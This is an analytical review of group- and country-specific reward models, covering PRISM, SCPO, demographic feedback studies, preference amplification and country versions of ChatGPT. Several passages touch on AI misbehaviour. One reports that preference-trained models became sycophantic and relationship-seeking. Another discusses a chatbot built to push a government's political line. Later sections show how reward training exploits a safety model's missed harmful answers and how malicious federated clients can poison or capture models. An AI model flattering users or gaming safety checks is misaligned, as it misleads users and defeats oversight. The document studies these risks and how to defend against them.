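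The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. If one in twenty concerns the relevant contrast, PRISM's nine Indian participants supply about nine useful labels, which is too few to estimate a national average. PLURAL's 100 people per country give a much better estimate. But if a question splits a country evenly, the estimated share has a standard error of five percentage points, and the sample includes only about five members of a minority that makes up 5% of the population.

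### Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization

Some countries have larger PRISM samples. At a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, presented a method called SCPO and tested it on seven countries with more than 20 participants each. It is the most direct test here of country reward models. SCPO starts from an existing global reward model and tries to learn a country's distinctive preferences without picking up its noisiest or most extreme labels:

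1. **Filtering.** The global model estimates the probability of each choice in the country's data. SCPO keeps only the pairs for which this probability is below a threshold, such as 0.5.
2. **Weighting.** Each remaining pair gets a weight of min(exp((r(preferred) − r(rejected))/β), 1), where r is the global model's score and β controls how quickly the weight falls.
3. **Training.** The country's model learns from the weighted pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

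With β = 1, a pair has a weight of 0.61 if the global model favours the rejected answer by half a point, and 0.05 if it favours that answer by three points. Reducing the weight makes sense if strong disagreement mostly comes from careless labels, and some of the most extreme examples did involve garbled text. But if a community holds the opposite view, SCPO gives the least weight to the pairs that show it most clearly.

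The researchers trained country versions of two reward models, a small one from OpenAssistant and a newer one, Tülu 3, with 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on held-out people from the seven countries was:

| Method | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, unchanged | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned on all of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 39.1% |
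| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Country data improved the weaker model by several points and the stronger one, Tülu 3, by less than half a point. The weaker model's gain more likely came from learning about chatbot conversations in general, which Tülu 3 had already done, than from learning national differences. If national differences explained the gain, Tülu 3 should have improved more. As with PLURAL, there is no comparison with a model trained on all the countries' pairs together.

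Filtering alone did worse than guessing because it trained the models to contradict the global model even where people agreed with it. On the pairs where a country's label conflicted with the global model, filtering alone raised OpenAssistant's accuracy to 63.0%, while tuned SCPO reached only 28.7%. Oh and colleagues regard a very high score on these pairs as a sign of bias. They call the pairs "true country-specific" but warn that this is only a convenient label, since a single annotator's disagreement with a model could reflect national culture, personal taste or a mistake.

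The results for individual countries are also uncertain. SCPO's largest gain over ordinary country fine-tuning was 6.7 percentage points, for Mexico. The reported percentages are consistent with a Mexican test set of 122 pairs, which would make the gain about eight pairs, and those pairs came from a handful of people.

A second test, on survey questions about global issues, gave a larger improvement. SCPO raised the similarity between the reward model's scores and national answers from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, averaged over four countries, though Australia's score fell slightly. The researchers chose these countries partly because SCPO had done well there on PRISM.

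### CommunityBench: groups that people join

People rarely choose their nationality, so they might agree more with members of groups they join voluntarily. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) studied 6,919 Reddit communities. It estimated each community's preferences from votes on comments and built 12,149 test questions, with an average of four possible answers each. In three tasks, seventeen language models received a description of a community and had to predict its favourite answer, estimate the support for each answer, or write a reply in the community's style. In a fourth task, they had to identify the community from its pattern of votes.

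The best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the community's favourite 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 38.6% and Grok-4 37.3%. Newer models may do better, but nobody could score close to 100%, because vote counts are a noisy record of what a community thinks. Even so, a short description of a community was no substitute for its members' labels. Models did better when they could read the community's conversations, and worse on communities with few subscribers.

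Models were much better at identifying communities, and GPT-4o reached 84.3% accuracy. But it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes, so it was mostly recognising topics and vocabulary. A model that can tell Brazilian conversations from Indian ones may likewise have learned only what each group talks about.

Even these communities disagreed a great deal internally. The average entropy of their preferences was 1.54, apparently in bits, equivalent to support spread evenly over about 2.9 answers. Part of this spread comes from smoothing the vote shares, so the figure can't be compared directly with disagreement inside a country. Still, it suggests that people who join the same group don't necessarily share preferences.

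### What to measure before grouping by country

The developer first needs a common set of answer pairs, translated into each country's main languages, in which the two answers differ in values. Several hundred people in each country should say which answers they would want for themselves. The developer can then calculate, for each topic, how much of the variation in these choices lies between countries. Shuffling the country labels among people and repeating the calculation shows how much between-country variation would appear by chance.

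The developer should also check whether language, religion, age or education predicts preferences better than nationality does. Some of these groups cross borders. If knowing a person's country doesn't improve predictions once the developer knows their language and religion, country is the wrong basis for separate reward models, even though countries differ on average.

If country still matters, the next step is the usual comparison of global, separate and partially pooled models on people who supplied no training data. The developer should also test another country's model, trained on the same number of people and pairs, which neither PLURAL nor SCPO includes. If a Brazilian model predicts Indian choices almost as well as the Indian model does, the benefit comes from better data in general. If it does much worse on contested pairs, nationality probably explains some of the benefit.

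The developer should also break down results by group within the country. Suppose a country model raises accuracy from 65% to 68% for the 90% of people in the majority, and lowers it from 60% to 50% for everyone else. National accuracy rises by 1.7 points, but the model does no better than guessing for the minority. In that case, the developer should let people choose a different model, or use the country model only as a starting point until they have provided their own labels.

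## Feedback from single demographic groups: how separate models can widen differences

When a developer trains separate models for two groups, each model may reproduce only its own group's majority view, and the models may then differ much more than the people do. A study of demographic groups in the United States and Germany measured how far such models diverge.

### The raters and their models

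Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people, roughly half in each country, for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. Each person rated five chatbot responses, drawn from a pool of 1,761, on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender. An uncensored language model wrote the responses, sometimes instructed to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the responses often differed in values.

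The paper reports that men found responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so if half of the women called a response toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Country made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on feedback from one group at a time. The groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50.

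| Groups compared | Quality judged | If 50% of the first group saw it, share of the second that would | Second group's model, relative to the first's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 45% | 0.035 higher |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 56% | 0.049 lower |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 59% | 0.046 lower |

Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the men's and women's models. For emotional awareness, the overall gain was 0.083, and the gaps between groups were more than half that size.

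Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Even if these groups were easier to please, that alone can't explain the gap, because DPO learns only from which response in a pair has the higher rating. If conservatives had rated every response one point higher than liberals did, both groups would have produced the same model. The gap must come from different rankings, ties at the top of the scale, or chance.

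The gap could be due to chance because the samples were small. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. The reported significance (p = 0.001) accounts for variation between the seven models, but all seven learned from the same raters, so another 138 people might have produced a different gap.

The study is evidence that feedback from different groups produces measurably different models. Because no group judged the model trained on its feedback, the study does not show that groups preferred their own models. It also does not show that the models differed more than the people did.

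### Keeping disagreement or settling it by vote

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues used everyone's toxicity ratings and varied how they handled disagreement:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement is useful information that developers shouldn't treat as noise.

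But averaging also reduces a disagreement to one label per response, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The problem was probably the voting. Each response had about three raters, who could easily choose three different points on a five-point scale, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why voting was barely better than using a single rater. Using only unanimous ratings worked worst, but those covered only about 15% of the responses. The experiment is good evidence against majority votes with few raters. It doesn't show whether keeping disagreement served dissenters better, because it measured only toxicity, by one judge's standard.

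### From 20 points to 97

Suppose 60% of community 1 and 40% of community 2 prefer answer A to answer B. As in the earlier 60/40 example, an accurate reward model for each community scores its majority's answer only 0.41 higher, but the next stage of training can exaggerate that small lead. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that the trained model's ideal probability of giving an answer is then proportional to

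π_ref(answer) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer that answer. They note that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the odds of A in community 1 are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to one. Community 1's model gives A about 98% of the time and community 2's gives it about 2% of the time. A 20-point difference between people has become a difference of about 97 points between models.

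The effect depends on where the majorities lie:

| Prefer A in community 1 | Prefer A in community 2 | Model 1 gives A | Model 2 gives A | Gap between people | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 98% | 2% | 20 points | 97 points |
| 52% | 48% | 69% | 31% | 4 points | 38 points |
| 80% | 60% | over 99.9% | 98% | 20 points | 2 points |

When the communities' majorities prefer different answers, training widens the gap, even if the communities hardly differ. When both majorities prefer the same answer, training can almost remove a real difference.

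The result also depends on the reference model. If it produces A 99% of the time, community 2's model will still produce A 63% of the time, although most of the community prefers B. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and reports it in experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Separate models can therefore also remain too similar, as the country adapters trained on survey data did.

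*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) measured how far copies of one model diverged in real training runs with feedback from either Democrats or Republicans. The training questions and candidate answers were identical, so only the politics of the feedback differed. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose different answers 40.9% of the time, averaged over five runs. With less intensive training, the figure was 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. The divergence therefore depended heavily on how intensively the models were trained, which is unrelated to how much the parties disagree. But the questions were chosen for their large partisan gaps, so the result doesn't establish that the models were further apart than the voters.

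### Matching the spread of preferences

Slocum and colleagues propose a remedy called Soft Preference Learning. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model does two jobs, keeping answers close to the reference and keeping them varied. Their method gives each job its own setting, β for closeness and α for variety, and the probability of an answer becomes proportional to

π_ref(answer)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

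With α = 1 and an even reference, community 1's model produces A 60% of the time and community 2's produces it 40%, so the models differ by 20 percentage points, as the communities do. However, text quality starts to fall when α is large, and the method worked best with α between the usual setting and a full match. At α = 0.2, twice β, the models still differ by 77 points.

Some disagreement between raters is noise. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this was probably random error. Favouring the majority answer helps to remove such errors, which matching the full spread of answers would reproduce.

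Matching the spread also doesn't give each person the answer they prefer. In community 1, a model that always gives A satisfies 60% of people. A model that gives A 60% of the time satisfies a random member only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), because its answers don't depend on what that person prefers. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a collection of reward functions that matches the spread can also be used to show people several good answers when opinion is divided. This avoids guessing which answer each person prefers, though it would be tiresome for every small matter of style.

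### What one global model does instead

A single model has no gap between communities, but it may simply give everyone the majority's answer. Suppose community 1 contains 80% of all users. Overall, 56% of people prefer A, and with β = 0.1 and an even reference, the single model gives A to everyone 92% of the time. In community 2, its answer matches a person's preference 42% of the time. Separate models raise this to 60%, and community 1 also gains slightly. The two models are very different, but both communities are better off on average, so a wide gap between models is not in itself a harm.

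A shared model may also make its users more alike. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews experiments in which writers who received ideas from a language model produced stories that individually scored higher for creativity but were more similar to one another. Separate models might preserve differences between communities, although each could still narrow the range of views within its own community.

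A developer can also reduce the majority's advantage within one model. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO, a training method that reinforces answers that earn more reward than others in the same batch. The paper argues that this favours common preferences, and instead compares each reward with the past average for users with similar preferences. In a film-recommendation test, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.7%, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. VPL, the method that adapts one model through a latent variable, reached nearly the same accuracy, 75.3%, but with a gap of 23.2 points, which average accuracy alone would not reveal.

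### People whom the group label describes badly

The improvement in the film test disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so the groups must reflect real preferences. Demographic labels often don't reflect them. In the toxicity example, 50% of women and 45% of men call a response toxic. Always guessing "not toxic" is right 52.5% of the time, and knowing each rater's gender doesn't improve that accuracy.

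In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether demographics help a model predict individual people's ratings. They used five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They gave Llama 3 a final layer that predicts ratings, as in a reward model, and trained it with and without each rater's age, gender, race and education. For people in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little, and an ID number for each person improved them much more. For new people, demographics barely improved on predictions from the text alone.

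The gains for known raters were concentrated among those with a unique combination of traits. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman of 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as an ID number would, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women. The raters were all from the United States, and Orlikowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which demographics helped and ID numbers didn't. Still, these results are direct evidence from language models that a person's own ratings are usually more informative than their demographic group.

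Low agreement within the groups supports the same conclusion. Ali and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 for both men and women. Many members of such a group will disagree with a model trained for it. In the amplification example, 40% of community 1 prefer B. If the two communities were equally large, a global model would give these dissenters B half the time. Separate models raise the average match from 50% to 60%, but community 1's model gives the dissenters B only 2% of the time.

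Letting people choose a model is an obvious remedy. Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group they are in, change it, or opt out of personalisation. This would work very well if A and B were the only issue, because everyone could pick a model that gave their preferred answer 98% of the time.

Letting people choose between the models helps much less when there are many issues. Suppose the communities have opposite majorities on ten unrelated issues, and each person has a 60% chance of agreeing with their own community's majority on each one. On average, people agree with their own community's model on 6 of the 10 issues. If everyone could choose the model they agreed with more, the average would rise only to 6.5. About 17% of people would be better off with the other community's model, but most people would still disagree with their chosen model on several issues. People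 would also need to know how the models differ, and those who never change a default setting would gain nothing.

Adapting to individuals addresses the problem more directly. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model given even a few of a person's ratings on highly controversial texts made significantly better predictions than a general model. With real preference data, however, the gains over a good shared model have been only about a point, as in the experiments with the Reddit workers and PRISM. A group model may still be a reasonable starting point for someone who hasn't provided any labels, provided their own labels can soon override it.

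### Models that shape the preferences they learn from

So far the communities' preferences have stayed fixed. If people come to prefer the answers they often see, differences between the models could also widen differences between the communities. Suppose that in each round of training, 10% of those who disagree with the model they use adopt its answer. With separate models, communities that started at 60% and 40% for A would be at 76% and 24% after five rounds, widening the gap from 20 points to 53. If both communities instead used a global model that favoured A, they would be at 76% and 65%, and the gap would shrink to 12 points as both moved towards A. The 10% rate is invented, and the real rate could be far lower, or even negative if people react against a model.

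Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analyse a related loop in which a language model learns from its users' beliefs and the users learn from the model. Users treat its view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's, where 1 means as much as one's own. With n users, the group becomes confident in a false belief if

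n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With equal weights, lock-in happens when the weights exceed 0.1 for 100 users, 0.22 for 20 users, or 1 for a single user. By this formula, splitting users among separate models makes lock-in less likely if trust stays the same. But people may trust a model more if it was built for their own community, and a model that learns from fewer people will probably give each of them more weight. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their proof concerns beliefs that can be true or false, so it applies to preferences only by analogy.

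The evidence from real use is limited. In a collection of conversations with GPT models, Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of users' messages after new versions came out. In some cases diversity rose over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. New releases can also attract different users or tasks, so the drops don't prove that the models changed anyone's views. In a simulation, 100 agents consulted an authority that summarised their beliefs, and after 200 rounds their initially divided opinions had nearly converged. But the agents were copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which may be easier to persuade than people.

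Both tests involve a single shared source of advice. The prediction that separate models would drive communities apart rests mainly on argument and on research into recommender systems, which choose content for each user. Randomised trials have produced conflicting results on whether such systems polarise people, and systematic reviews have reached no firm conclusion. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* measured only the half of the loop in which people's feedback affects the models.

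### Regrouping on fresh data

Most of a person's demographic labels stay the same even when their views change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed groups, and that this could disadvantage users whose needs change. The concern is reasonable, but neither they nor Ali and colleagues followed people over time in their experiments, so the size of the problem in language models is unknown.

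A developer can regroup people periodically using recent labels, and use the earlier checks to tell real change from unstable clusters. But the group's own model may no longer produce the comparisons needed to notice a change. If it gives answer A 98% of the time, two answers sampled from it will include both A and B only about 3% of the time, so people who have come to prefer B will rarely be able to show it in their feedback. Collecting 100 useful labels would then take about 3,000 comparisons, against 200 for a model that gave each answer half the time.

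The comparisons used for regrouping should therefore include answers from other groups' models, or answers written to express different values. New labels may also reflect what people have come to expect from using the model. To estimate this effect, the developer could randomly assign a small share of willing users to a model that presents both answers to contested questions, and later ask everyone to judge the same pairs. If the two sets of users come to prefer different answers, the group's model is changing the preferences it is supposed to follow, and retraining on those preferences would reinforce the change.

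## Country versions of ChatGPT: which values a community may change

A reward model can predict a community's preferences perfectly and still do harm, because some preferences are about how to treat other people. Developers of separate models therefore need rules that apply to every community's model and that no local preference can override. OpenAI published rules of this kind in February 2026, when it explained how it adapts ChatGPT for individual countries. The rules set out how models should behave and don't show that OpenAI trains a reward model for each country, but a developer who did train one per country would also have to decide which values a community may change.

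### What a local version may change

Most countries can't develop a leading AI model themselves. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, OpenAI (2026) offers to adapt its models to a country's languages, accents, laws, and cultural norms and values.

The limits come from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). Each rule has one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Neither users nor developers can override a root rule, such as the ban on detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. Guidelines cover matters like swearing, and the context of a conversation is enough to override them.

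A few red-line principles apply to every deployment. OpenAI will not let anyone use its models for serious harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out large-scale manipulation or exclusion of people, and uses that erode participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises for products offered directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT. People should have easy access to safety-critical information, and localisation may not override any rule above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. One such rule requires an objective point of view, so a local version may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. The Model Spec also has a rule that no topic is off limits, which it illustrates with a question about Tiananmen Square. That rule is only a guideline, but a local consumer version should still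 answer the question because the higher-level objectivity rule forbids omissions that could keep users from forming an informed opinion.

Local law can restrict answers further, as long as it is consistent with the red lines. If the law requires the model to omit something, each affected response must include a notice of what type of information is missing and why. The model must also identify anything it adds for legal reasons. Users who see that something is missing can look for it elsewhere, but the notice doesn't help those who have no other source.

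Developers who build on OpenAI's models and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions have more freedom. OpenAI encourages but doesn't require them to keep the consumer promises, and its usage policies still apply. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so even though the user may not know about the instruction.

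OpenAI updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* list changes mostly about teenagers, false premises and the model's own limitations, and none about localisation.

### Estonia's school app and the reported UAE version

Estonia's version of ChatGPT is a study aid for upper secondary schools, part of a national programme that Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes. Educational psychologists in Estonia wrote 19 criteria for how a good tutor behaves, and the programme continuously tests the app against them. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons, and can direct a student in distress to Estonian support services.

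OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes the app as a version of ChatGPT with customised prompts, which suggests that the adaptation consists mainly of written instructions. The programme doesn't use students' conversations to train the underlying model, so those conversations are unlikely to become preference pairs. A reward model trained on students' choices might even have learned to favour finished essays over questions, since a student with a deadline may well prefer a finished essay. The roughly 900 students who tried the app before its release liked being asked questions, but they weren't necessarily facing deadlines.

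The pilot covers about 20,000 students in 154 schools. By March 2026, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. In May, the education minister said that about half of the students were using it, Fintech Baltic reports. OpenAI (2026) gave a figure of over 20,000 students that month, which probably counts everyone with access. The programme is now expanding across general and vocational education, according to a 13 November 2026 notice from Eurydice, a European education information network. Researchers from the University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app's effect on learning. Apolitical reported no learning results but expected findings later in 2026.

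The version for the United Arab Emirates is more controversial, and less is known about it. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, on a version for the country's government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI adapts such versions through post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text. Post-training can involve reward models, but Albergotti doesn't report whether it did here.

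OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where the law restricts an answer. Albergotti imagines, for example, that in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, ChatGPT might tell someone who asks about gay rights that the request breaks the law.

OpenAI's work in the UAE has since grown. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four deals signed on 2 November 2026. Under one, officials use OpenAI's models to help check permit applications against regulations, starting with food imports, but make the final decisions themselves. A G42 subsidiary also agreed to bring OpenAI's models to the country's government, businesses and schools for five years. These deals don't establish whether a chatbot with an official political outlook is in use.

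Schools use the Estonian app through an educational subscription, and the UAE version was reportedly for government staff. Both therefore seem to fall outside OpenAI's promises for consumer products, including objectivity. The red lines still apply, but it is unclear whether they would stop a chatbot from repeating the monarchy's views to civil servants. If the same chatbot advised the public, there would be a stronger case that it manipulates people or erodes civic participation.

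### Who speaks for a country

When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, the programme behind these versions, it promised AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". It also promised to spread "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. But the customer is usually a government or a company close to one, such as G42, whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

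A government can reasonably decide some things for everyone, such as how schools teach. It has a much weaker claim to decide which political opinions a chatbot should express, because citizens need independent information to judge the government. Even a freely elected government represents a country imperfectly on most questions people ask a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues surveyed five countries and found that people's values varied widely within each one.

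A developer can measure how far an official version departs from what residents want by asking a representative sample of them to choose between pairs of answers, only one of which follows the government's specification. If only 40% choose the official answer, the model represents the government's view, and the developer shouldn't present that view as the country's. A high figure is harder to interpret where criticizing the government is dangerous, because people may choose the official answer out of caution.

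### Outsiders, dissenters and members who consent

The case for a common limit depends on who would be harmed.

Outsiders have the strongest claim to protection. If every member of a community wants help defrauding or persecuting another group, their agreement is irrelevant, because the victims had no say. Collecting more labels from the community would only help its reward model predict this preference more accurately, and no model should satisfy it.

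Some dissenters inside the community only dislike the local model's answers, and they can switch to another model if the developer offers one. Others are harmed by how their neighbours use the model. If an employer asks the model whom to hire, and it has learned from PLURAL's respondents to favour men for jobs, a woman who applies gains nothing by using a different model herself. Common limits should protect her for the same reason they protect outsiders.

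The case for overruling a community's members is weakest when they consent to the risk. A religious community may want a model that encourages fasting, and adults who understand the medical risks can reasonably choose it. The common rule can require the model to always mention serious risks, which leaves the choice to the user. People must also be able to withdraw their consent, and children can't give it in the same way adults can. Estonia had to change its law in December 2025 before schools could use AI applications in formal teaching, partly because of its rules on minors' data.

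### Personalisation within bounds

Researchers discussed such limits before chatbots adapted much to their users. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argued that language models already served the small, mostly US-based group of workers who supplied the feedback. They called this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In one project they cite, about 20 workers contributed 80% of the data. Kirk and colleagues expected openly personalised models to give people more control, but also to reinforce biases, profile users and divide societies. The calculations on demographic feedback showed that separate models can widen differences between groups.

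They proposed three tiers of rules:

1. National or international restrictions that nobody can change.
2. Further restrictions or requirements chosen by the company that provides the model.
3. The individual user's own preferences, within the first two tiers.

There is no tier for communities, so a group reward model would have to fit between the company's rules and the individual's preferences. OpenAI's policy also partly reverses the top two tiers, because its models follow local law only where it is consistent with the company's red lines. This matters when a government causes harm, because a national rule in the first tier could require that harm, and only international rules or a company's refusal could prevent it. The drawback of OpenAI's policy is that a private company decides which laws its models will follow.

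The same four researchers wrote about the subject again in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalisation's effects over time, cites that paper. Experiments have since tested some of the concerns. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: a generic model, one given a description of the person, one trained on everybody's PRISM ratings, and one that also adapted to the person's own ratings.

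People preferred both of the models trained on PRISM to the other two, but adapting to individuals added little to training on everyone's ratings. Training on PRISM also made the models more sycophantic (inclined to tell people what they want to hear) and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded this behaviour in short conversations, but it may be bad for them in the long run, so even sincere preferences can be a poor guide to people's interests. The model trained on everyone's ratings had the same problem, so developers need to limit sycophancy whether or not they train separate models.

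*Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) applies the idea of bounds to toxic language. It compares ways of adjusting a model to each user's sensitivity without retraining it, and treats the adjustment as a layer that people can inspect and that operates within broader safety rules. If the layer is too permissive, people can use it to produce abuse. If it is too strict, it may suppress dialects, replies to hate speech, or slurs that a group has reclaimed. The risk of suppressing such speech is a good reason to let communities adjust some of the rules about language.

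### Whose values the limits express

The main objection to common limits is that they are also somebody's values. OpenAI largely concedes this in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which calls deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" inherently value-laden. For example, under the objectivity rule, a model should describe different views on euthanasia without taking a side, but should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Most people would agree with that division, but someone had to decide where each question belongs.

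One reply is to base the limits on human-rights law, which comes from negotiations between governments rather than from a company. This gives a developer good grounds for refusing to assist torture or slavery, but it helps less with disputes about speech. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict expression to protect public order or morals, and a government could cite that exception to defend the restrictions a developer wants to resist.

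Another reply is to keep only the limits that different communities already share. Suppose that in three communities, support for a ban on helping with fraud is 95%, 92% and 90%, while support for a ban on mocking religion is 90%, 85% and 30%. Both bans have majority support on average, but only the fraud ban has it in every community. This test prevents a large community from imposing its values on the others. However, it also lets any community veto a limit, even a community that wants to harm outsiders, and it does little to protect a minority that is unpopular everywhere.

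Developers can also ask the public to deliberate. In pilot studies, OpenAI had about 1,000 people review its models' behaviour and its proposed rules. It changed some rules as a result but acknowledged that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A later public consultation, Collective Alignment, led to further changes in September 2025. The public's role has been advisory, and OpenAI's staff make the final decisions.

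None of these replies makes the limits neutral, but having no limits wouldn't be neutral either, because each community's majority would then decide how to treat everyone else. The objection is most persuasive against a long list of limits, especially limits on what consenting adults may ask for, and much less persuasive against a short list that protects people who never agreed to the harm.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

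Adding up the scores for local and common values is the easiest way to combine them, but it can let a community's preferences outweigh the common rules. Suppose a harmful answer earns 5 points from the community's reward model and a penalty of 3 from the common rules, for a total of 2, while a safe answer scores zero on both. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer, the ideal trained model would give the harmful one nearly 500 million times as often as the safe one.

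A penalty of 6 would reverse the result for this community but perhaps not for another, because reward models don't share a scale. A fixed penalty is also less effective when more of a community prefers the harmful answer. If 95% of members prefer it, an accurate reward model scores it 2.9 points higher, and a penalty of 3 is just enough. If 99.9% prefer it, the gap is 6.9 points and a penalty of 3 is too small.

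A hard constraint removes prohibited answers before the local reward has any effect:

maximise r_local(x, y) over the answers y for which h(x, y) ≤ τ

Here h is a harm score that uses the same standard for every community, and τ is the highest harm score allowed. An answer that scores above τ is prohibited, however high its local reward. Reinforcement learning still requires a reward for every answer, so a developer can limit local rewards to between −5 and 5 and give every prohibited answer −20, which ranks it below every permitted one.

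Under the Model Spec, root rules are hard constraints that no user or developer instruction can override. But language models learn such rules imperfectly, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### One safety model and one set of tests

The harm score can come from a separately trained safety model that all communities share. Its training labels record whether an answer would harm someone, regardless of whether the annotator likes it. The developer collects these labels from many communities, then freezes the model so that no community's preference data can change it. The frozen model has to check answers during local training and again before users see them, because local fine-tuning can erase what the starting model learned.

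A hard constraint fails when the safety model mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, and training for the local reward can make these missed answers much more common. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are harmful and earn a local reward of 5, the other half are safe and earn zero, and the safety model misses 1% of the harmful ones. With β = 1, the trained model would give one of the missed answers about 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so almost always. Developers therefore need to look for missed answers after each round of training and add them to the safety model's data. They should also be suspicious if the local reward rises sharply while the harm score stays just below the threshold.

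Every group model should then pass the same tests. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a small set of examples meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's rules as possible. A set like this is good at finding rules that a model breaks often, but it can miss rare violations. If a model breaks a rule 1% of the time, five test cases have only about a 5% chance of revealing it, and a developer would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance. The most serious rules therefore need many more cases than the others.

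Each community can contribute cases to the shared tests that outsiders would miss, such as a local insult or a common type of fraud. Every model should be tested on all of these cases in every language it supports. The pass mark for common limits should be the same everywhere, and each model should reach it separately.

### Malicious clients with a model of their own

In federated learning, the server can't read the clients' data, so malicious clients are harder to notice. If the server simply averages the clients' models, a client with 1% of the weight can raise a parameter of the global model by one unit by sending back a copy in which that parameter is 100 units too high. *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Ye, Fang et al., 2023) calls for more work on defences against attacks, especially where clients use different models.

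Clustering can protect other clients from those who prefer harmful answers. Suppose five clients out of 100 always prefer harmful answers to refusals, and the other 95 always prefer refusals. IFCA will tend to put the five in one cluster, where their updates no longer affect the models everyone else uses.

But those five clients now have a reward model for harmful answers. In a pooled model with equal amounts of data, the harmful answer would score 2.9 points lower than the refusal. In their own cluster, no client prefers the refusal, so training keeps raising the harmful answer's score. SR-FCA, which discards extreme updates within each cluster, wouldn't necessarily help, because if an honest client ended up in the malicious cluster, its updates would be the extreme ones.

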